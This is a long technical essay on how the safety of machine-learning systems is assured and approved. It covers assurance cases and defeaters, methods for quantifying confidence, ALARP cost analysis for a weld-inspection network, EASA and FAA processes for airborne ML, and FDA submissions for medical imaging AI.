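| 3. Operation-time measures | Share of dangerous errors that monitors or a second sensor catch | Some errors, such as missed objects, may have no effective check |
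| 4. Design-time measures | Better data, a different model, a narrower operating domain | Only new evidence from categories 1 and 2 can show that they worked |

Burton argues that one category of evidence is rarely enough, and that each can strengthen the assumptions behind the others. For example, a low failure rate is more reassuring if category 2 evidence shows that the errors do not come in long runs.

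SMIRK's results for the construction worker show a gap in this scheme. The monitor caused most of the misses by rejecting correct detections, but Burton's measure for category 3 counts the errors a safeguard catches and leaves out the correct outputs it discards. Finding this problem requires testing the whole component with the monitor on.

Even if every measured property meets its target, Burton acknowledges that a "leap of faith" remains between the evidence and the failure rate in use. A later paper from his group, *Addressing uncertainty in the safety assurance of machine-learning* (2023), looks for the uncertainty in three places. Suppose developers argue that an out-of-distribution detector makes a pedestrian recognition system safer:

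- **Context.** They must define which inputs are unlike the training data. This is hard if they can't fully describe what pedestrians look like.
- **Evidence.** They must measure how well the detector works, although the inputs it should catch are rare.
- **Inference.** They must show that such inputs cause a significant share of the failures. If most failures occur on ordinary inputs, even a perfect detector would hardly help.

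A confidence interval covers only the statistical part of this uncertainty, so it can be very narrow even when the developers have misunderstood the operating domain. One remedy in the paper is to simplify the task, for instance by requiring the system to detect every obstacle, human or not. Developers then no longer need to define a pedestrian, but this change would make SMIRK brake for traffic cones.

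### Looking for defeaters

*Evaluating the Effectiveness of GPT-4 Turbo in Creating Defeaters for Assurance Cases* (2024) classifies defeaters by the part of the argument they attack. SMIRK's case provides an example of each:

| Target | Type | What the case relies on | Defeater |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claim | Rebutting | The component identifies pedestrians regardless of their appearance | It misses the construction worker in nearly 9% of nearby images |
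| Inference | Undercutting | Because it passed on the verification images, it will work throughout the operating domain | The people in those images walk the same routes as those in the training images |
| Evidence | Undermining | An inspection record shows that the requirements are right | The inspectors came from the same organisations as the paper's authors |

The first defeater is a reason to think the claim is false. The other two claims may still be true, but the developers need better grounds for them.

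The argument templates that Bloomfield and colleagues wrote for Dstl include a pattern for handling defeaters. The assessor starts with a claim and a level of confidence in it, lists sources of doubt, such as an omitted hazard or thin test coverage, and works out how much confidence is left. A side claim must justify this adjustment. In many cases the adjustment is qualitative, and the developers address each defeater until the assessor no longer considers it significant. Another technique is to write a counter-case, which argues that the claim is false.

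Bloomfield and the computer scientist John Rushby made this search central to a method they introduced in *Assurance 2.0* (2020), after seeing conventional cases struggle with autonomous systems. Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Cases*, assess a case from four perspectives:

1. **Logic.** The top claim must follow if all the claims beneath it are true.
2. **Defeaters.** The developers must resolve every doubt or explicitly accept it as a residual doubt.
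3. **Probability.** The assessor may estimate how strongly the evidence supports each claim.
4. **Residual risk.** The accepted doubts must be negligible together as well as individually. Ten minor warnings from a code-checking tool may be acceptable when 100 are not.

The goal is a conclusion that no credible new information would change. This standard is demanding for machine learning because field data often change what developers believe about a model.

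Developers can also make a case look well tested by answering only easy objections. *Defeater Cards* (2026) may be referring to this when it warns of "confidence-inflating" defeaters. It proposes recording the reasoning, assumptions and severity for each defeater, including those the team dismisses, so that a reviewer can check whether the dismissal was fair.

### Adding up the doubts

Suppose a top claim depends on three sub-claims: the requirements are right, the model meets them, and the tests represent real use. An assessor doubts these by 5%, 5% and 10%. The probability that at least one is false is at most 5 + 5 + 10 = 20%, so the assessor can be at least 80% confident that all three are true. This limit holds however the sub-claims depend on each other. If they are independent, the confidence is

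0.95 × 0.95 × 0.90 ≈ 81%.

Confidence in the top claim cannot exceed 90%, the confidence in the weakest sub-claim. The calculation also assumes that the three sub-claims are enough to establish the top claim. If the assessor has a further 10% doubt about that, the lower limit falls to 70%.

Both calculations give low confidence for large arguments. With 20 sub-claims and 5% doubt in each, the lower limit on confidence is zero, and confidence is 36% if the sub-claims are independent. Bloomfield and Rushby (2025), in *Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments*, therefore no longer recommend either calculation for general use. They choose a formula based on how the sub-claims relate to the main claim. The table applies five of their formulas to three sub-claims with confidences of 90%, 85% and 80%.

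| Relationship | Calculation | Confidence in the main claim |
|---|---|---|
| All are necessary, dependence unknown | Subtract the sum of the doubts from 100% | At least 55% |
| All are necessary and independent | Multiply the confidences | 61% |
| Each supports the claim by itself, but they share weaknesses | Take the highest | 90% |
| Each supports the claim by itself, and their doubts are independent | Multiply the doubts and subtract from 100% | 99.7% |
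| Each covers an equal share of the possible situations | Take the average | 85% |

The choice of formula matters more here than small errors in the inputs. Averaging suits a claim about a single journey, which might take place in sun, rain or snow. Bloomfield and Rushby also suggest it for arguments that deal with separate hazards. But if the main claim is that the system is safe from all three hazards, confidence in it can't be higher than 80%, because the claim is false if any sub-claim is false.

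### When two results count as little more than one

Suppose two test results support the same claim, and each leaves 10% doubt. If they could be wrong only for unrelated reasons, the combined doubt is 10% × 10% = 1%.

Now suppose that both tests ran in the same simulator, and that there is an 8% chance that the simulator is too unrealistic for either result to count. The combined doubt is then

0.08 + 0.92 × (0.02 / 0.92)² ≈ 8%.

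The second result reduces the doubt only from 10% to 8%. More runs in the simulator could not reduce it below 8%, but a few track tests that check the simulator might. Shared test data have the same effect, since wrong labels or an unrepresentative sample can spoil every result that relies on the data. All of SMIRK's test results depend on one simulator.

Bloomfield and Rushby show that two results that each justify 49% confidence could together justify anything from 49%, if they address exactly the same concerns, to 98%, if they address entirely different ones. If the results were independent, they would justify 74%.

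However, Bloomfield and Rushby's way of allowing for possible dependence can make an assessor less confident when favourable evidence is added. In one example, testing gives 95% confidence in a claim and automated code analysis gives 90%. If the two are independent, the combined confidence is 99.5%. Bloomfield and Rushby then multiply this by 90%, their confidence that the two methods are sufficiently different, and get just under 90%, which is lower than testing alone gives. The multiplication treats the claim as having no support if the methods turn out to be similar, but the tests would still support it, so the combined figure should be at least 95%.

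Assessors can model more complicated dependencies with a Bayesian network, a diagram of how each uncertain fact affects the others. Bloomfield and Rushby use invented numbers to model software that passes its tests. Their inputs imply that a pass raises confidence in the software's correctness only from 98.5% to 99.5%, and that faulty software would pass 33% of the time. Checking first that the specification is testable lowers this pass rate to 13%, which makes a pass more informative. An assessor should therefore ask how likely a result would be if the claim were false, as well as how confident the developers are after seeing it.

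### The dispute over numerical confidence

Defenders of numerical confidence point out that words can mislead too. Bloomfield and Rushby mention that people planning the Bay of Pigs invasion interpreted "fair chance" differently. They also find numbers useful for deciding where more evidence would help most, and how much to relax the requirements for less dangerous systems. But they acknowledge that people can rely too much on numbers, citing the Challenger space shuttle disaster, when managers relied on risk estimates despite engineers' serious concerns about seals in cold weather.

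Graydon and Holloway (2016), in *An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments*, reviewed 12 methods for NASA and found cases where nine of them gave implausible answers. For the other three, they had no suitable worked example to modify. Bloomfield and Rushby respond to several of the counterexamples:

- **A hidden gap.** If 19 sub-claims have high confidence and one has very low confidence, many methods still give a high overall score. Bloomfield and Rushby reply that their logical check would already have rejected the weak sub-claim. This deals with extreme gaps but not moderate ones. If 19 sub-claims have 99% confidence and one has 80%, all might pass the check, and the average would be 98%.
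- **An arbitrary division.** Two sub-claims at 95% and 50% average 72.5%. Splitting the first into ten parts at 95% each raises the average to 90.9%, although the evidence is the same. Bloomfield and Rushby call this contrived, because each part would deserve less confidence than the whole. Their own weighted average provides a better reply: if the ten parts share the original half of the weight, the result stays at 72.5%.
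- **An ignored hazard list.** In one method, reducing confidence in the list of hazards from 99.9% to 0.01% lowered confidence in the system's safety only from 90.0% to 86.4%. Bloomfield and Rushby multiply by the confidence in the list, so their result would fall from 89.9% to 0.009%. This reply is convincing.

A method that avoids known counterexamples may still be inaccurate, and Graydon and Holloway found little evidence that any method was accurate. In one experiment, 31 master's students rated steps of an argument on a five-point scale. When they rated the same step again, their two ratings typically differed by 0.6 to 1.0 points. The method's predictions differed from the students' ratings by about as much, 0.7 to 1.1 points. But the researchers had used the same experiment to set the method's parameters, and the students could have been wrong. In a survey about another method, 21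 safety experts saw a presentation of the method but no data on its accuracy. Thirteen agreed that the method would make assessments more accurate, and eight were neutral.

Numbers are easier to defend for comparing options than for approving a system. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) adopts Assurance 2.0 partly for such comparisons. In one part of its example, multiplying the confidences puts overall confidence at 22%, while adding the doubts gives a lower limit of zero. Slides by Bloomfield for the consultancy NCC Group (2024) likewise present the calculations as a way to explore trade-offs. In the slides' approach, the evaluator judges in a written statement whether the system is adequately safe.

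### Deciding that the risk is low enough

The evaluator also needs a standard for how much risk is acceptable. In Britain, risk must be as low as reasonably practicable (ALARP), which means the operator must keep reducing it until the cost of going further is disproportionate to the benefit.

*Is Your Model Risk ALARP?* (Di Francesco, Forest and colleagues, 2025) applies this principle to a neural network that looks for weld defects in X-ray images (radiographs). The team included staff from the Health and Safety Executive, Britain's workplace safety regulator. The paper compares three options: an inspector checks every image for £350, the network is used alone, or the inspector checks only those images in which the network reports one of the two more serious defects. These are cracking and lack of penetration, where the weld metal does not reach deep enough. The table gives the expected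 cost per radiograph, including repairs and any later failure of the weld.

| True state of the weld | Inspector | Network | Hybrid |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defect | £350 | £93 | £44 |
| Cracking | £1,350 | £3,156 | £3,441 |
| Porosity (gas pockets) | £850 | £2,424 | £2,283 |
| Lack of penetration | £3,350 | £4,502 | £4,825 |

Nobody knows the state of a weld in advance, so the best option depends on how common defects are. If the three defects are equally common, the hybrid is cheapest when more than about 84.5% of welds are sound.

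The network correctly classified all 60 test images with lack of penetration, yet relying on it costs £1,152 more per such weld than using the inspector, because the team allowed for errors that a small test could miss. Their statistical method estimates a 1 in 64 chance that the network will call such a weld sound. Under their assumptions, a failure costs about £97,500 on average, so this chance adds around £1,500 per weld, far more than the inspector's fee. The allowance is reasonable, since 60 correct answers cannot rule out an error rate of nearly 5% at 95% confidence.

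More testing could reduce this uncertainty. Di Francesco and colleagues calculate that perfect knowledge of the network's error rates would be worth at most £5,107 per 100 radiographs with lack of penetration. They treat the risk as low as reasonably practicable (ALARP) once further verification would cost more than it is worth.

The cheapest option may still fall short of ALARP. Suppose 90% of welds are sound and the three defects are equally common among the rest. On the study's figures, the average cost is £391 for the hybrid and £500 for the inspector. But the hybrid would miss about seven in every 100 defective welds, while the inspector, whom the team assumes to be perfect, would miss none. Having the inspector check every image would cost about £285 more per radiograph before counting failures, and would avoid about £175 in expected failure costs. The hybrid is therefore cheaper overall,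 but under ALARP the operator would still have to argue that spending 1.6 times the benefit is disproportionate. Real inspectors also make mistakes, which would strengthen the argument for the hybrid.

### Whether assurance cases lead to better decisions

Developers write an assurance case to persuade, so they may notice evidence that supports the system's safety more readily than evidence against it. *Automating Semantic Analysis of System Assurance Cases using Goal-directed ASP* (2024) recommends searching for defeaters and writing counter-cases to reduce this confirmation bias. The advice is sensible, but there is little direct evidence for it. Graydon and Holloway describe a method in which assessors judge both how sufficient and how insufficient each piece of evidence is. The method's developers reported that this reduced confirmation bias, but only from preliminary experience.

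Neither the student experiment nor the expert survey compared decisions made with and without an assurance case. A better test would give two groups of assessors the same evidence, with several serious faults planted in it, and add a structured argument for only one group. Researchers could then count how many faults each group found and how many sound systems it rejected.

Language models could take over some of the reviewing. Yu and colleagues turned established review criteria into formal rules and used them to prompt four models to review assurance cases from healthcare, the car industry and computing. DeepSeek-R1 did best, followed by GPT-4.1, and both found real problems. But the models sometimes invented problems or made comments too general to help the developers, so Yu and colleagues concluded that people still had to refine the reviews. Much more capable models have appeared since,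 so these results are weak evidence of how well current models would do.

Yu and colleagues scored the reviews for coherence, usefulness and informativeness. A review can score well on all three and still miss the most important fault. SMIRK's mismatched limits for the five-image requirement would make a good test if the model received the whole assurance package and not only the argument diagram.

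It may be easier to trust models to suggest defeaters, which *CoDefeater* (2024) tried in two case studies. An assessor can easily discard a poor suggestion, but if a model approves a faulty case, people may not look further. If the assessor reviews the case with the same model that the developers used to write it, the review is less independent, and the assessor may overlook the same faults the developers did.

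## Approval of machine learning in aviation

Aircraft manufacturers usually argue that a design is safe by submitting evidence for each objective the aviation authority has published. In March 2024 the European agency EASA published objectives for machine learning in a 283-page concept paper, *Guidance for Level 1 & 2 machine learning applications*.

A concept paper is not law, but EASA can bind an individual applicant to one through a special condition, which is an extra requirement for a design that the existing rules do not fully cover. It did this in April 2022 after receiving a proposal to install a deep neural network under its rules for small aeroplanes. EASA's *Trustworthiness of Machine Learning based Systems* (2022) requires the applicant to "demonstrate compliance with each applicable objective" in the concept paper's first edition (2021) and to plan the development accordingly.

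### The W-shaped process

Reviewers cannot trace a trained network back to its requirements, so EASA asks for "learning assurance" instead. *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification*, by Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer, gives EASA's definition, under which the applicant must take planned steps to show, with adequate confidence, that "errors in a data-driven learning process have been identified and corrected". The model must also meet its requirements at a stated level of performance, generalise well enough and be robust.

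Engineers usually draw aircraft development as a V, with requirements and design going down the left side and tests coming up the right. EASA worked out a W-shaped version with Daedalean, a Zürich company that makes camera systems for aircraft, in a joint project that EASA and the company reported on in March 2020. One of the project's examples was a system that guides a pilot to the runway using camera images. For such a system, the W works roughly like this:

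1. **Requirements.** Engineers decide what the ML component must do and describe its operating domain, such as the distances, approach angles, runways and light conditions it must handle.
2. **Data.** They collect and label images, check their quality, and keep separate sets for training, tuning and testing.
3. **Training.** They train candidate models and record how they produced each version.
4. **Verification of the trained model.** They test the chosen model on independent images, usually on an office computer. This completes the first V.
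5. **Implementation.** They convert the model into a form that the aircraft's own computer can run.
6. **Verification of the implemented model.** They test the converted model on that computer.
7. **Integration.** They test the whole guidance system against the requirements from the first step.

Two rounds of verification make faults easier to locate. If the model fails in step 4, the cause is probably the data or the training. If it passes step 4 but fails in step 6, the likely cause is the conversion.

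The steps resemble those of AMLAS, but from step 5 onward the established aviation standards for software and hardware also apply. With these standards, engineers can show that the onboard software follows its specification. But according to Bezzecchi and colleagues, they cannot tell from the software alone whether it still behaves like the trained model, so they have to check that in the wider system.

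EASA also prefers applicants to rely on the finished, frozen model rather than the tools that produced it. An applicant who wants credit for a reliable training process must qualify the training software as well.

### What meets an objective

The table gives three examples from the concept paper, as Bezzecchi and colleagues summarise them. The last column applies them to the runway system.

| Objective | What EASA asks for | Evidence that can meet it | What would overturn that evidence |
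|---|---|---|---|
| DM-07 and DM-08 (data) | Clear data quality requirements, and a check that the data meet them | Label inspections, coverage of the operating domain, collection records | The domain includes wet runways at night, but the data do not |
| LM-04 (generalisation) | "quantifiable generalization bounds" | Tests on varied and difficult independent data, with theoretical analysis | Images from one landing appear in both training and test data |
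| LM-06 (conversion) | A record of every change to the trained model, and proof that none degrades its behaviour | Both versions run on the same images, with the results compared | The onboard version makes errors that the original did not |

LM-04 is the hardest of these to meet. EASA hoped that the MLEAP project would find practical ways to do it, but theoretical bounds proved inconclusive for deep networks. Test data offer a simpler route. If developers test a single finished model on fresh data, the number of possible models, M, in the earlier formula for the generalisation gap is 1. The formula then limits the difference between the measured error rate and the true one:

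√(ln(2/δ) / 2n).

With 100,000 independent images and 95% confidence (δ = 0.05), the difference is at most 0.43 percentage points. But images from one landing, like those from one SMIRK run, are not independent. If the 100,000 images come from 500 landings, n could be closer to 500, which would raise the limit to about 6 percentage points.

Both figures are bounds on errors per image, but neither shows that the system is safe, because aviation safety targets are usually failure rates per flight hour. The applicant still has to argue how many wrong images in a row would mislead the pilot, and how often that would happen.

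LM-06 also depends on what the team measures. Suppose storing the model's numbers less precisely shifts the detected runway by half a pixel, and each pixel covers 0.03 degrees. The detection score would hardly change, but from three nautical miles away on a normal three-degree approach, the shift corresponds to about 28 metres along the runway. The team should therefore compare the estimated position before and after the change, because the pilot relies on that estimate.

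EASA does not prescribe tools or processes for meeting its objectives, and *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation* (2026) calls this an open question. This freedom is useful while methods are changing quickly, but it also means an applicant may not know whether the evidence is sufficient until EASA has reviewed it.

### Explanations for engineers and for pilots

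EASA defines explainability as the ability to give people understandable, reliable and relevant information about how an application produces its results, in enough detail and at the right time. It divides the audience into two groups.

Engineers, authorities and accident investigators need technical explanations. These can include heatmaps, rules extracted from a network, and documents that relate outputs to inputs in the safety analysis. EASA also expects the system to record data, so that the applicant can monitor it in use and investigators can reconstruct an accident.

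Pilots and air traffic controllers need information they can act on. For the runway system, this might be whether it has found the runway, how certain the detection is, and whether the aircraft has left the conditions the system was designed for.

Explanations for engineers and explanations for pilots need different tests. Engineers can check an explanation's fidelity by changing the highlighted part of an image and seeing whether the output changes. For pilots, the applicant could run simulator trials in which the system's guidance is sometimes wrong and count how often pilots reject the wrong guidance. An explanation could pass the fidelity check and still leave pilots trusting bad guidance.

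EASA expects extra safety measures to reduce the remaining risk when nobody can fully explain a model. The European Cockpit Association, which represents pilots, is stricter. In Halldale's *Navigating the Runway*, it considers "black box" systems unsuitable for safety-critical work if people cannot understand or track their inputs, processing and decisions. A strict reading of this position would exclude almost every deep network. EASA's approach is more workable, but it depends on how well the extra measures perform, and the runway monitors that Dario and colleagues tested performed poorly.

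### How much evidence a system needs

EASA grades applications partly by how much authority the AI has. The four main levels below come from a paper EASA (2026) presented to Asia-Pacific aviation authorities in September, and the sub-levels follow mefby's *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (2026), a blog essay on EASA's latest draft.

| Level | Role of the AI and the person | Illustration |
|---|---|---|
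| 0 | The AI processes information in the background and has no link to a decision | Sorting sensor records |
| 1A | The AI adds to what a person perceives | Marking nearby aircraft on a display |
| 1B | The AI helps a person choose, and the person decides | Suggesting a cruising altitude |
| 2A | The AI acts towards the person's goal, and the person can override it | Steering along a taxi route that the pilot chose |
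| 2B | The AI and the person work towards a shared goal, and the person can override it | Replanning a flight together around a storm |
| 3A | The AI decides, and a person steps in when alerted | A cargo drone with a remote supervisor |
| 3B | The AI decides, and no person is involved | The same drone without a supervisor |

Engineers separately assign each function a development assurance level (DAL) based on how much harm its failure could do. DAL A is for functions whose failure could cause a catastrophe, such as the loss of the aircraft. B is for hazardous failures, C for major ones and D for minor ones. Two Level 1 functions can need different DALs. An altitude adviser and a traffic display are both Level 1, for example, but a pilot who trusts a display that misses an oncoming aircraft is in far more danger than one who receives a poor altitude suggestion.

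The AI level mainly affects the evidence about people. At Level 2, the applicant must show that the crew can work with the AI and take over from it, and at Level 3 that remote or automated oversight works. The DAL affects how thoroughly the applicant must develop and test the system. According to mefby's essay, applicants at every level carry out the full initial analysis of safety, security and ethics, but the depth of the later work varies.

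ML components cannot currently be approved for the most dangerous functions, whatever the evidence. Bezzecchi and colleagues report that EASA will initially accept them only below levels A and B, the two most critical levels, and only if they were trained offline on labelled examples. An applicant cannot claim a lower level just because the network is a small part of a larger system.

Mefby's essay describes a "net safety benefit" rule in the proposed Issue 03 of the concept paper, under which a function that makes flying safer overall could qualify for a DAL one step lower. The rule would never apply to the most catastrophic failures, and an EASA board would judge each claim. The idea is reasonable, since refusing a useful warning system can also lead to deaths. But a traffic detector is meant to prevent mid-air collisions, which are too rare for a trial to show a reduction. Applicants would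 probably have to justify the lower DAL with simulated encounters, or with evidence of how much earlier pilots notice other aircraft.

EASA applies the same principle to AI tools that organisations use on the ground. A tool needs qualification if people rely on its output without a full and independent check, but may not need it if there is such a check.

### Where the European rules stand

EASA published its first proposed AI rules, NPA 2025-07, on 10 November 2025. The proposal responds to the EU AI Act and sets general specifications for Level 1 and Level 2 systems in all areas of aviation. EASA told Halldale that safety-related systems may not keep learning in operation. Organisations would instead retrain models offline and introduce each update through a documented change process. They would also have to define performance indicators, detect deviations and keep records that investigators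 can trace.

120magl's *How EASA is Building Trustworthy AI for Safer Skies*, an unofficial summary on a drone website, lists systems that the proposal excludes, including systems whose failure could be catastrophic and AI verification tools whose output no human independently checks. If the summary is right, the proposal may be less restrictive than the concept paper, because it would not automatically exclude level B functions.

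Comments on the proposal closed in March 2026. *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (Ryan, 2026) reported that EASA's rulemaking system still listed it as awaiting responses to those comments on 10 September. A second proposal will add the general framework to the rules for each area, such as aircraft design and air traffic management. *EASA opens consultation on AI in aviation* (Unmanned Airspace) reported that EASA had planned the second proposal for 2026, but it had not been published when Ryan wrote. Until EASA adopts both proposals, applicants will continue to depend on special conditions and similar agreements for individual projects.

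EASA released Proposed Issue 03 on 3 June 2026 and describes it as the last concept paper planned under its current AI roadmap. It adds Level 3, reinforcement learning and symbolic AI, which reasons from explicitly stated knowledge. Comments were due by 12 August, and on 5 December EASA's document page still had only the proposed version.

These rules may be ready long before most of the systems they cover. Andrew Mitchell, head of training at the flight school FTE Jerez, told Halldale that EASA expects no approvals at Level 2 or 3A before 2035, and approvals at Level 3B only in 2050.

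### The FAA's project-by-project approach

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) started from individual projects instead of a general list of objectives. Its 2024 roadmap sets out seven principles, which Bezzecchi and colleagues summarise. The FAA wants to use existing aviation rules wherever they work, begin with low-risk functions, and rely on industry standards. It separates "learned" AI, which stays fixed after training, from "learning" AI, which changes in use, and will approve only learned AI at first. It also warns against treating AI as a person, because responsibility must stay with the designers.

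When a project raises a new problem, the FAA and the applicant record their agreed solution in an issue paper. Collins Aerospace used this process for a small neural network that suggests a cruising altitude to the pilot. The network replaces a conventional algorithm that needs much more computing power. Collins chose it partly because the risk is low, at DAL D, and submitted descriptions of three things:

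- the network's design, purpose and operating domain
- the training data and how the team collected and used them
- test results for accuracy and reliability

The FAA approved an issue paper that sets out how such evidence can satisfy the airworthiness requirements for several types of equipment. The approval covers only the method, so Collins still has to produce the evidence for each product. Bezzecchi and colleagues, one of whom works for Collins, report no accuracy figures.

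In Autonomy Global's *Certifying the Future*, Ford, who described the Collins project, sees no need to "reinvent assurance". Ford thinks engineers should verify a function by its behaviour and its effect on safety, whether or not it contains a neural network. This approach suits the cruising altitude function unusually well, because the old algorithm can supply the right answer for as many test cases as Collins wants, and engineers can compare the new function's output with it directly. Camera systems depend much more on the quality of their data, and no algorithm can supply the right answer for every possible view of a runway.

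Agogino and colleagues wrote their NASA report partly to help the FAA develop its guidance. Their list of necessary evidence covers requirements, data, model choice, performance, implementation and integration, along with verification of each. Performance evidence must cover the model during development, the finished model, and the version converted to run on the aircraft.

The report also defines evidence more strictly than many developers do. A document or test log counts only if it comes with a statement of fact that someone can verify. For example, a folder of 10,000 test images and results becomes evidence only when the team states that the model found the runway in 9,870 of them and a reviewer can check the count. The report leaves open how much evidence is sufficient at each level of criticality, which is often what an applicant most needs to know.

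A newer report for the FAA comes closer to an assurance case. In it, Paul, Prince and colleagues apply the Overarching Properties to an AI system that aligns an aircraft with the runway. Any approved product should have these three properties: its specified behaviour is what people need, it behaves as specified, and anything beyond the specification does no unacceptable harm. The third is especially difficult to show for a neural network, which lacks traceability. The team uses arguments with explicit premises to find and reduce the risks, so a reviewer can challenge each premise separately.

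### A joint standard

Without a shared standard, a manufacturer may have to prepare different evidence for Europe and the United States. The standards organisations EUROCAE and SAE set up a joint committee in 2019 to prevent this. Its standard, called ED-324 in Europe and ARP6983 in the United States, also uses a W-shaped process and learning assurance. The first version will cover only levels C and D, because the committee could not agree on guidance for A and B.

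The draft of SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025) went out for comment in August 2025, when the target for publication was June 2026. EUROCAE's annual report (2026), released that June, still listed the standard as under development, and there was no sign of publication by early December. EUROCAE also plans a study, due in June 2027, of what the standard lacks for reinforcement learning.

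EASA worries that the standard will arrive too late for its own rulemaking, and wants it to cover air traffic systems as well as aircraft. The FAA objects that the standard concentrates on how developers build a model and includes too little about the model they deliver. In meetings with industry, the FAA has described six characteristics of a trained model for which it expects applicants to set requirements and provide evidence. The right-hand column of the table gives possible evidence for a system that looks for other aircraft.

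| Characteristic | Meaning | Possible evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Precision | How closely outputs match the expected answers in the data | Distance between predicted and labelled positions |
| Behaviour | What the model does inside and outside its operating domain | Separate tests in clear air and in cloud |
| Expected error | How large the error is likely to be in use | Miss rate over independent encounters |
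| Confidence | How good the calculated output is, in statistical terms | Confidence interval for the miss rate |
| Sensitivity | How much a disturbed input changes the output | Tests with increasing haze and vibration |
| Data completeness | Whether the data cover all valid inputs | Encounters counted by distance, angle, background and light |

The FAA's position has merit because developers can follow every step of a process and still produce a poor model. But most of the evidence in the table is of little use without records of how the team built the data sets, because testing the finished model may not reveal leakage between them. An authority needs evidence about the development process as well as the finished model, and applicants who want approval in both the United States and Europe should expect to supply both.

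### Daedalean's traffic detector

Daedalean has tried to take a camera system through the whole approval process. Aviation Week's *Daedalean Advances First AI Applications With EASA Project* describes the company's second project with EASA, which followed the landing project and studied a traffic detector that warns the pilot of nearby aircraft. Daedalean applied for certification in December 2021. By April 2022, the FAA had written an issue paper for the project and EASA had opened a formal review item, and the company hoped for approval in 2023.

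The process took much longer. By June 2025 the authorities had completed two of four planned audits, according to a sponsored article (AIN, 2025). Daedalean was seeking approval at DAL C for aeroplane and helicopter versions, and by then expected it at the end of 2025. In August 2025 the European company Destinus announced that it would buy Daedalean and use the technology in unmanned aircraft, according to AOPA, a pilots' association. It is unclear whether either authority has approved the detector since. The delay does not show which part of the process was difficult, because money, staff and the authorities' inexperience could all have contributed.

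One unsolved problem is how to establish the correct labels for test images. Daedalean told AOPA that its network can detect wires that are only a few pixels wide and almost invisible to the pilot. People cannot reliably label a wire they can hardly see. The developers would need another source for the wires' positions, such as a precise map or a laser scan, and would have to show that it lines up with the camera image to within a few pixels. Otherwise the test could count a correct detection as a false alarm or fail to record a missed wire.

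Daedalean also planned to upgrade its landing system to DAL B by 2024, so that it could control the aircraft directly in an emergency landing. EASA's concept paper and the first version of the joint standard cover systems only up to DAL C. A pilot who receives landing guidance can look out of the window and reject it, but during an automatic emergency landing there may be nobody who can. The applicant would then need much stronger evidence about the network, or an independent backup that can land the aircraft.

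## Approval of medical devices, and the EU AI Act

Medical regulators have approved far more machine-learning systems than aviation authorities have. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) alone has authorised more than a thousand AI-enabled devices, most of which analyse medical images. A hypothetical example is a network that looks for a collapsed lung in chest X-rays. Radiologists still read every image, but the software moves suspected cases to the top of their list. The main danger is delay, because a patient whose collapsed lung the software misses may wait while radiologists read the flagged images first.

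### What goes into an FDA submission

Most AI devices reach the US market through the 510(k) route, in which the maker argues that a device is substantially equivalent to one already on sale. The top claim is therefore a comparison, and the maker does not have to show that the failure rate is below a limit set for all such devices.

The FDA's *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions*, a draft from January 2025, recommends what the file should contain. It is not binding and would not be even in its final form. The FDA has made finishing it a lower priority, placing it on the "B-list" of its guidance agenda. Makers can still use the draft to anticipate reviewers' questions. The table applies the draft's main recommendations to the collapsed-lung model.

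| Part of the file | Contents | Claim it can support | What would overturn it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data description | Hospitals, patients, X-ray machines, and how experts decided the correct answers | The test images resemble those the model will meet | The same patients appear in the training and test data |
| Overall performance | Sensitivity and specificity, with confidence intervals | The model finds enough cases without too many false alarms | Much worse results at a new hospital |
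| Performance by subgroup | Results by age, sex, race, hospital and machine | No listed group does much worse than the rest | A larger sample shows that one does |
| Labelling | Intended use, test results and known limits | Radiologists can tell when not to rely on the model | Radiologists misunderstand it in a usability test |
| Monitoring plan | How the maker will detect falling performance | The maker will notice a decline | The plan counts flags but not missed cases |

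Subgroup results are often too imprecise to show whether a model meets its target. Suppose the test set contains 300 collapsed lungs and the model finds 279, or 93%. It finds 228 of the 240 X-rayed on fixed machines (95%) but only 51 of the 60 X-rayed on portable ones (85%). The portable group matters because hospitals use portable machines for patients who are too ill to move. But its 95% confidence interval runs from about 74% to 92%, so the model could have a serious weakness in this group or could meet a target of 90%. With 240 portable cases and the same 85%, the interval would be about 80% to 89%, which is entirely below the target.

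The most important subgroup may be defined by something other than demographics, such as prior treatment. In *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging* (2020), Oakden-Rayner, Dunnmon and colleagues tested a network that detects collapsed lungs on a public set of X-rays. Its AUC was 0.94 for patients who already had a chest drain, the usual treatment, and 0.77 for those who did not. Only the second group would benefit from a faster reading. A file that broke the results down only by age, sex and race could miss this difference.

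The FDA does not require an explanation with each result. In the draft, it says explanatory displays can help users but can also seriously mislead them, so a maker who includes one should test it with the people who will use it. If the company adds a heatmap, it should test whether radiologists catch more of the model's mistakes with the heatmap than without it.

### What cleared devices disclose

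Outsiders see only a summary of the file. Wu and colleagues reviewed the summaries of 130 devices in *How medical AI devices are evaluated* (2021). For 126 of them, the maker reported only retrospective tests, which use data that hospitals had already collected. For 93, the summary did not report testing at more than one site. Only 17 summaries mentioned performance by demographic subgroup.

Reporting had not improved much by 2024, when Muralidharan and colleagues published *A scoping review of reporting gaps in FDA-approved AI medical devices*. Of the summaries for 692 devices, 3.6% gave the race or ethnicity of the patients tested, about 18% gave their age, and fewer than half included detailed performance results.

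These reviews show that a hospital usually cannot check whether a device was tested on patients like its own. A result missing from the summary may still be in the confidential file, so the FDA may have had it when it approved the device. The FDA's draft includes examples of a model card (a short standard description of the model and its results) and of a 510(k) summary that contains one, but makers do not have to use either.

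### Updating a model within approved limits

Suppose the company wants to fix the weakness on portable X-rays by retraining the model. Normally a change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness needs a new submission. A predetermined change control plan avoids this if the FDA approves the plan along with the device. The guidance on these plans is final: the FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025) dates from August 2025. A plan has three parts:

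- **Description of modifications.** The company lists the changes it expects to make, such as retraining on images from new portable machines. The intended use stays the same.
- **Modification protocol.** It sets out how it will collect the data, retrain, test and release each update, including the results an update must achieve.
- **Impact assessment.** It weighs the benefits and risks of each change, alone and in combination, and explains how the protocol controls the risks.

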